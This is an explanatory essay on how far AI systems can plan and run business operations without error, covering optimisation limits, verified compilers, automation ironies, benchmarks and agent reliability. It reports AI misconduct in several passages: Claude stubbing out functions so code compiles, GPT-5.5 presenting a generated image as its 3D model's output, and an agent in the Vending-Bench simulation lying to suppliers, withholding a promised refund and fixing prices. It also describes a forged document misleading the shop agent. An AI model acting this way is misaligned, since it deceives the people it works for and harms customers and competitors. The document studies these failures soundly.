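| Execution | Suppliers, drivers and shop staff carry out the plan | All of them, or the machines that replace them |
| Checking | Someone compares the results with the goal | Managers, or a second system |

Machines could take over most of these stages. Choosing the goal is an exception, because a system can suggest a goal for the firm, but the owner still has to accept or reject it.

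### A correct answer to the wrong question

If the manager defines cost as the money spent on buying, moving and storing heaters, the best plan is to order none, because that costs nothing. The system has solved the problem correctly, but the manager left out the requirement that the shops have heaters to sell.

Anyone would notice that error, but the next one is less obvious. The manager adds that the plan must cover last year's sales of 300 heaters, and the system finds the cheapest way to supply 300. But the shops ran out last November. They had only 300 to sell, and more customers may have wanted one. The new plan looks sensible and meets the specification, but the shops run out again.

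The manager now works out the cost of ordering too few heaters or too many. The firm buys each heater for £20, sells it for £50, and clears any that are left for £10. Each missed sale therefore loses £30 of profit, and each unsold heater loses £10. Suppose demand is equally likely to be any number from 200 to 600. Ordering one more heater raises expected profit as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%, so the best order is 500.

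Even though this plan is free of error, the shops will run out of heaters in about one year in four and have some left over in the other three. Missed sales and leftovers will cost an average of £1,500 a year. No planner, however intelligent, could do better if it had to order in advance and knew only the range of demand.

### When demand changes

Suppose the retailer orders 500 heaters, and then a rival opens nearby with lower prices. The retailer sells only 150 and loses £10 on each of the other 350, or £3,500 in total.

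Whether the planner made an error depends on what it could have known. If the rival had announced its opening months before, ignoring the announcement was a mistake. If nobody outside the rival knew, the failure would be due to chance under Reason's definition. The firm loses £3,500 in both cases, so a plan without errors can still fail.

Rivals are especially hard to predict because they react. Suppose a retailer and its rival will each hold a sale on one of two weekends. The retailer does well only if they pick different weekends, and the rival does well only if they pick the same one. If the rival's system is equally good and can reproduce the reasoning behind the retailer's choice, the rival will match it every time. The retailer's safest policy is to pick at random, though it will be wrong half the time. A firm with a much better system than its rival's might do better than that, but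 the two firms can't both do well, even if they buy the same superintelligence.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a planner may also lack what it needs because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and is spread among many people. Statistics omit this knowledge because they combine things that differ in location or quality. The manager of a seaside shop may know that the hotel next door replaces its heaters every October, while head office sees only a total for the region. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change, so whoever decides must hear about changes quickly. He concluded that people on the spot should make decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about everywhere else.

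Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, which is much harder than planning one firm's stock. He also conceded that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the price system. An AI system that talked to 40 shop managers every day could collect far more local knowledge than a head office that reads monthly totals. His argument therefore shows that a clever planner needs good sources, but it doesn't rule out a machine having them. The argument is stronger where the knowledge doesn't exist yet, since customers may not decide what they would pay for a heater until the first cold evening.

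### When the best plan is out of reach

The retailer must also choose one of five weekdays for deliveries to each of its 40 shops. There are about 9 × 10^27 possible timetables. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly 300 billion years to check them all.

Good methods skip most of the possibilities, so the number of possibilities alone doesn't make the problem hard. But once shops have to share lorries and drivers, finding the best timetable belongs to the same family of hard problems as route planning. The system may then be unable to find the best timetable in a reasonable time, although nobody has proved that a method fast enough for every case is impossible.

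Suppose the system stops searching for the cheapest timetable and setton one that costs £101,000 a year. It can often also prove that no timetable could cost less than, say, £100,000. The retailer then knows that it is losing at most £1,000 a year, even though it doesn't know what the cheapest timetable is. The result departs from what was intended if the retailer asked for the cheapest timetable, but not if it asked for one within 1% of the cheapest, as a sensible manager would.

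Herbert Simon, whose 1965 forecast about AI failed, won a Nobel Prize for studying how firms make decisions. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that he saw human rationality as "bounded", because information is costly and people can't know many of the consequences of a decision. They therefore "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. Simon's *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978) describes two ways to do this. A planner can find the best solution for a simplified world, such as one where lorries never break down, or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

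A faster machine can use a more realistic model and find a better solution to it. Simon's argument implies that the machine will still have to simplify something, but we can't infer from it how much will be lost by doing so. For patio heaters, the loss may be too small to matter.

The no-free-lunch theorems look like a more fundamental limit. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. They compared methods by how many different options each has to test. Suppose the retailer can order 400, 500 or 600 heaters, and each size is either cheap or expensive. This gives eight possible patterns. A planner that tests the sizes in ascending order finds a cheap one on the first test in four patterns, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining pattern has no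 cheap size. Testing the sizes in any other order gives the same counts.

Over all possible problems, then, a method that always moves towards better results does no better than one that always moves towards worse ones. But real business problems aren't random patterns. Ordering 501 heaters costs almost the same as ordering 500, and a planner can use that. Wolpert and Macready explain that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on, which is why many methods work well in practice. Their theorems rule out a planner that is best at every conceivable problem, but they give no reason to think that a machine couldn't beat every human planner at stocking shops.

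### Problems without an agreed solution

Suppose the seaside shop loses money, and the owner asks the system whether to close it. Closing it would raise profits but leave a small town without a hardware shop. Staff, shareholders and residents may disagree about what a good outcome would be even if they accept the same forecasts.

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that, for many problems of social policy, no policy can meaningfully be called correct or false, and that talk of "optimal solutions" makes sense only after severe qualifications. If this is right, a machine can't offer an error-free answer to such a problem, because people haven't agreed on which result would be correct. It could still help by showing who would gain and who would lose. The argument has little to do with most stock plans, where the firm knows roughly what it wants.

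### A better designer

A proponent can accept all these limits and reply that they matter less than the errors people make every day. Human planners forget orders, misread figures and stock what sold well in their last job. If a machine used local knowledge to narrow the forecast range for heaters from 400 to 100, the average cost of missed sales and unsold heaters would fall from £1,500 to £375. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, a critic of careless automation, concedes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if someone can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately.

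The proponent can add that a good designer questions a bad brief. A system with any information about how shops work would check with the owner before accepting a goal that left shelves empty. It might also detect that heater sales stopped suddenly in every shop last November, and suggest that stock had run out. This is a good reply, because machines can then reduce errors in the goal and the specification as well as in the plan.

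However, the system can only ask about what it flags as unusual. If the owner would rather lose money than turn away a regular customer, but has never told anyone, a plan that turns some away may look normal. Even when the system asks the right question, a person has to answer it and may answer badly. If the system guesses instead and guesses wrong, the error is no longer human, but it still harms the firm. The reply therefore supports promising far fewer errors, if the machine is the better designer, but it doesn't support promising that there will be none.

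### Software with a proof

Engineers have come close to eliminating error in some kinds of software. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. If it has a bug, it can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. When translated by one widely distributed compiler version, a program that tested whether 1 was greater than 255 returned "yes".

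One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a mathematical proof that its output does the same thing as the original program. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof. Yang and colleagues found six silent bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs involved instructions containing a number too large for the space the processor allows. The formal description of the processor left out that limit, so the proof couldn't rule these bugs out, but the next program in the chain caught them.

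CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong translations, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. Their tool didn't generate some common features of C, such as text strings and numbers with decimal points, so the test was incomplete. The result is still strong evidence that proof can remove a whole class of errors, since the other compilers had many bugs in the parts that CompCert's proof covered.

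Engineers now rely on CompCert where failure would be very serious. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in the software of a nuclear plant safety system, whose designers strictly avoid any extensions without a proof.

The remaining errors are mostly in what the proof assumes. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) lists what users of the proved part of CompCert still have to trust: the formal descriptions of the languages involved, the tools that turn the proved design into a working program, and the proof assistant. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports newer bugs in CompCert, including a rarely used instruction that it printed in the wrong order and two instructions with incorrect formal descriptions.

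According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the proof applies only if the original program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as using a position outside a list. The proof also covers only the translation, so if a programmer types 5,000 heaters instead of 500, the compiled program will contain the same error.

A developer could also prove that the retailer's planning program never plans for more stock than the warehouse can hold, or that every timetable it produces costs at most 1% more than the cheapest possible. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, so AI that was good at writing proofs could make such guarantees much more common. But no proof about the program can show that customers will want heaters, or that minimising cost was the right goal. Yang and colleagues suspected that many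 compiler bugs were beyond verification because nobody had written down precisely what the compiler should do, and most firms have written down much less about what they want from their stock.

### The people who are left

Bainbridge studied the control of industrial plants, where designers had tried to remove unreliable people by automating their work. She saw two ironies in this. The designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designers also leave whatever they couldn't work out how to automate to people, who may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support.

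One of these tasks is watching the machine. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A manager at the retailer who has to approve 10,000 order lines every morning will probably stop reading them after a few months without a fault.

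Taking over from the machine is even harder. Skills fade without practice, and people usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. The machine can also mask a worsening problem. Suppose one supplier delivers later every week, and the system covers the gaps by moving heaters between shops. Managers see full shelves until there are no spare heaters left to move. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor such unusual changes and fail in ways that people can't miss.

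Her most serious objection is that the task may be impossible. The firm expects people to judge whether the system's decisions are right, but installed it because it decides better than they do. They can't repeat its calculations in time, so they can only ask whether the results seem acceptable. The system might have to use slower or less efficient methods for them to follow its reasoning.

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's 1983 paper to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches for trouble. Unlike in 1983, a second AI system could do the watching without getting bored. But Bainbridge had already asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working. A second system is most useful if it fails in different ways from the first. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which is why comparing them worked so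 well. But they mention an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared many errors. Two AI systems built on the same model and given the same sales records and brief could easily make the same mistake and agree that the shops need 300 heaters.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, the retailer could have its managers plan stock for a few products themselves each season. The expense is hardest to justify when the system works well, yet Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. A retailer whose system almost never fails may therefore have to spend more on keeping a few people able to plan stock than one whose staff have to step in every week.

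## How well do AI systems solve business problems on their own?

How many staff a retailer must keep trained to plan stock depends on how much of that work today's AI systems can do alone. Results so far vary enormously, and much of the variation seems to depend on how clearly the problem is stated. AI has lost money selling snacks, but it has also done better than Google's engineers at a task that a program could score.

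### When a program can score every answer

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. People have to prepare the ground first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its use in mathematics, explains that they describe the problem in words and supply a first program, usually a naive one. They also need an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any program AlphaEvolve produces. The system then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

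1. It picks programs from its collection, along with some prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best of the correct programs join the collection.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ in length and complexity, so the search doesn't get stuck on minor variations of one idea.

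Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits and those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job, and its evaluator tested each version in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google DeepMind reported that the formula recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, which is a lot at Google's size. AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1% because the routine took up about a twentieth of that time.

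These are real business problems, and AlphaEvolve solved them though it is far from general AI. It used versions of Gemini that newer models have long since surpassed. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists computer circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other uses.

But the method needs an evaluator, and writing a good one can be most of the work. Even in mathematics, where the goal might seem clear from the start, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions. A retailer could use the same method on its delivery timetable only if it had a simulator that modelled its lorries, drivers and loading bays.

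### A million lines in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, is probably the largest well-documented engineering job that AI has done with little human labour. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

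He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial run on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, and at least two others checked it for errors, seeing only the changes and not the first copy's reasoning. Another copy made the corrections.

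After eleven days, the new version passed every test on six kinds of computer. The tests included nearly 1.4 million checks on one of them. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but nobody has tested this estimate.

Bun's old code and tests gave Claude an unusually complete specification, but Claude still misread an instruction. When Sumner asked it to get all the parts to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the eleven days watching for problems like this and correcting the process.

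The tests didn't catch everything either. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

Outsiders can check part of this account. Anthropic says Claude Code has run on the new Bun since June 2026, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. The rewrite is therefore in daily use, but it doesn't meet Gary Marcus's test of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, because the code had bugs and an expert supervised the work.

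### Office work against professionals

Most business tasks don't come with ready-made checks, so somebody has to judge the result. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals from the same field then compared an AI system's work with a person's, without knowing which was which.

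In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and international standards. In another, a supervisor has to combine two investigators' reports on an insurance claim. The average task takes a person about seven hours.

The usual GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work or called it a tie. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 4.1 led at the test's launch in 2025 with 47.6%. OpenAI later gave its GPT-5.5 a score of 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. OpenAI published no GDPval score with GPT-6 Astra, but it did include results from AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Astra scored 41.4% on that test, more than double the 18.1% of the company's previous model.

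GDPval counts ties in the AI's favour, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that an earlier OpenAI model won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.5 scores far above that.

Work that wins a comparison can still contain mistakes. If two quotes for a customer both contain a wrong price, the grader still has to prefer one or call it a tie. The launch winner was especially good at formatting and slide layout, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer instead of judging appearances.

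GDPval's tasks are also simpler to navigate than real office work, because each comes with the relevant material and none requires asking a colleague what the client meant. Brand and Burnham contrast this with APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, consulting and legal work in which agents have to find what they need among irrelevant files. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files can't explain the whole difference, because its developers deliberately chose tasks that AI found hard.

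### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid for, mostly collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a piece of arranged music. Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours, though half took less than 12, and the average price was $633.

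At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were crude. In about 18% of cases the agent delivered corrupt or unusable files, and in 36% the work was incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranked Claude Fable 5 first in July 2026 with 15.8%, more than six times the earlier leading score. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The Decoder had first reported 16.1% for Fable 5.

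| Test | Where the tasks come from | Average time for a person | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals write tasks based on their jobs | 7 hours | 47.6% at launch, then 84.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers write tasks | 2 hours | 30% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers supply finished projects | 29 hours | 2.5% at launch, then 15.8% |

Better models don't account for all of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project and little suitable software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the newest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while most models had $50. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and better software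 when it scored only about 4%, so newer models probably explain much of the increase since then.

The average Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task, but length seems to explain little of the difficulty. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, although they do on METR's software tasks. Agents could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that take people hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled person. Many projects also require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and game development.

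This weakness also affects AI systems that check other AI systems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it accepted about the same share of older AI models' projects as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people had rejected at least about two-thirds of the projects it accepted. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model it had built. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

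The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be a poor consultant. The score can also understate how useful AI would be to a firm. An almost finished floor plan counts as a failure, for example, but it still saves time for a designer who can quickly correct it.

### Claude runs a shop

In the examples so far, the AI was told what problem to solve. Running a business also means deciding what to do next, often when customers want something different from what is good for the firm. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers and answered customers on the office's messaging system,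 while people filled the fridge.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although almost all of its customers were employees. After someone pointed this out, it announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them again within days.

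Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. For a day or so, Claudius wrote as though it were a person and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. It opened shops in New York and London, and it rarely lost money in a given week anymore. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, especially a rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote.

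A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages about eternity through the night. The second agent reduced discounts, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It was built on the same model as Claudius and seems to have had the same tendency to please customers.

Claudius also remained easy to mislead and missed legal problems. It was ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee explained that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It offered someone work as a security guard at less than California's minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters used a forged document to persuade it that the board had ordered it to stop charging. It gave away a games console, among other things, and lost more than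 $1,000.

A human shopkeeper would probably not make these mistakes, though one with hundreds of joking customers might make others, and the reporters were trying to make the system fail. The second phase is good evidence that an AI system can run a very small shop at a profit with help from people, but weak evidence that it could run a larger one alone.

### A vending machine in simulation

Andon Labs can run many more trials in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a small daily fee. It has to find products, order them by email, set prices and restock the machine. Each step is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent stays consistent over a long period.

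In the original version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its results varied widely between runs, so a firm that chose the agent for its average could have had a much worse result. In one run, it mistakenly treated an order as delivered, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

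Andon Labs later made the simulation harder by adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, a record at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even the best agent missed most of the available profit.

Some of the $8,000 came from conduct that a real firm would be held accountable for. The instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it lied to suppliers about other offers. In a version with competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. The goal was partly to blame, because a bank balance after one year doesn't include the cost of a lawsuit the next year. This behavior also suggests that a poor measure of success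 can be more dangerous with a more capable agent, because the agent finds more ways to raise its score.

### More code, similar profits

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a study published in early 2026. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a valuable gain but far short of a singularity.

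Most of those three years came before agents were any good, so the survey is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. McKinsey's more recent *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

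A technology can be useful without raising profits. If every furniture shop uses AI to cut delivery costs by 5%, competition may force them all to lower prices, and customers get the benefit. Some of the value also never appears in company accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth about $172 billion a year to American users by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it.

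According to MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding is only part of the work, and somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to want it.

Download counts wouldn't reflect some benefits. For example, rewriting Bun made it more stable, which helped its users without giving them a new product. But if a firm's main difficulty is finding customers, more code won't solve it.

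### Slow adoption or missing ability?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and organizations take to adopt them. A laboratory can release a better model in a few months, but a hospital then has to test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible when the model is wrong.

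Their main historical comparison is the electric motor. Many factories first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took decades, even though the motors had worked from the start.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think caution is often sensible. They cite a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate to its developer but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time specifying tasks and supervising AI. Brand and Burnham expect much the same even if AI reaches top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since workers would delegate more and spend longer checking.

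The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that AI isn't spreading like earlier technologies, because workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganize anything, and many already had. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But starting to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than rearranging a factory, and the executives in Yotzov's survey who used AI for an hour and a half a week would also count as adopters.

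A better reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. A coding agent can rewrite a firm's old software so that other agents can use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Sumner says his team would never have rewritten Bun by hand, because doing so would have stopped other improvements for a year. Most other firms would probably find such a rewrite harder, because they don't have such thorough tests and aren't owned by an AI company. Still, one of the obstacles that slowed past adoption is now much smaller for at least some kinds of work.

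AI's abilities are also improving quickly, though that doesn't guarantee useful results everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve faster at AI research than at the broader work that firms pay for. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that progress is not very narrow. Experienced workers evaluated AI on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and the results showed mostly steady improvement across many kinds of task, with few sudden jumps. The study leaves out tasks involving pictures, sound and physical objects, which are the hardest for agents.

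Slow adoption plausibly explains why firms that could use AI for office tasks see so little effect on their profits. It can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index or in Project Vend, where the agents had the brief or the shop from the first day and nobody had to reorganize anything. Those agents failed because they lacked the ability to do the work well. Better models and stricter procedures made Claudius profitable in most weeks within a year, so that part of the gap may close much faster than manufacturers could rebuild their factories.

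## How often do AI agents fail when nobody checks them?

An AI-run shop that makes a profit most weeks can still refund the wrong customer on any given day. An average score doesn't measure an agent's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. Whether a firm can leave the agent unsupervised depends on that reliability.

Suppose a retailer tests two agents on customer refunds, and each gets 60% right. The first handles every cash refund correctly and every card refund wrongly, and 60% of the refunds are in cash. The second has a 60% chance of getting any refund right. The retailer can give the first agent all the cash refunds and leave the rest to staff, but it can't safely give the second agent any refunds, because nobody knows in advance which ones will go wrong.

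### Four parts of reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have long treated reliability as more than average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents and divides reliability into four parts.

| Part | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Run every task five times |
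| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword the request, change data formats, make tools fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Have another model look for broken rules and rate the damage |

One simple measure of consistency gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is the share of its runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The retailer's first agent would therefore score 1 on each kind of refund and the second about 0.04, although their average success rates are the same.

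The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

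Average success rose steeply from the older models to the newer ones, while reliability rose much less. In the group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the weakest agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable agent completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues call the gains in reliability small, but how small they look depends partly on the scale. The most reliable agent fails about 70% less often than the weakest one, and its reliability score is about 58% closer to a perfect 1. Measured this way, reliability still improved less than success, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

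Progress also varies with the kind of work. According to the tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, average success rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent has only a few ways to do a task in an airline's booking system but many on the open web. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps for the same reason.

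Most agents still worked well when a tool failed or data arrived in an unfamiliar format. Several did much worse when the researchers reworded the request, especially on the GAIA benchmark. Customers won't all phrase a request the same way, so an agent that passed a firm's trial with one wording may fail with another.

The agents' own confidence is only a modest guide to which answers need checking. On the airline tasks, given one case that GPT-5.5 got right and one it got wrong, there is a 72% chance that it was more confident about the right one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An automated judge also found that GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of cases, but this figure is rough because the judge, GPT-4o, is an older model that makes mistakes of its own. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

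The first version of the study, from February 2026, understated how consistent agents were because its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. The final version corrects this and also blocks several ways agents could find the GAIA answers instead of working them out. The main finding held after both changes, but it is still based on two benchmarks and one set of agent software for each.

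For the newest models, the evidence about average success is better than the evidence about reliability. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Gemini's average score was 77.4%, so much of its failed work must have been partly right. If every pass earned full marks, its failures averaged about 58%. A person could often finish such work, but a firm that sent Gemini's work to clients unchecked would send faulty work more than half the time on tasks like these.

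### How errors add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long jobs, by the same arithmetic that LeCun applied to tokens. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a 100-step job succeeds 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs without an error, the agent would need to get 99.99% of its steps right.

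Like LeCun's argument about tokens, this estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that can repair its errors. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to about 90%.

How often agents can correct their mistakes depends on the work. Newer agents recover from mistakes better, but Kwa and colleagues found that they still seem to struggle when they get no clear feedback or have to look for information. A coding agent finds out within seconds that a test has failed, but an agent that orders 5,000 patio heaters instead of 500 may get no sign of the error until the heaters arrive.

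Errors are also not independent. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in one job out of ten, gets ten of that job's 100 steps wrong as a result, and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of its steps right on average, but it completes 90% of jobs without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Its failed jobs are much worse, though, because each contains ten mistakes that are consistent with one another and may look deliberate to anyone who checks.

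### From half the time to four times in five

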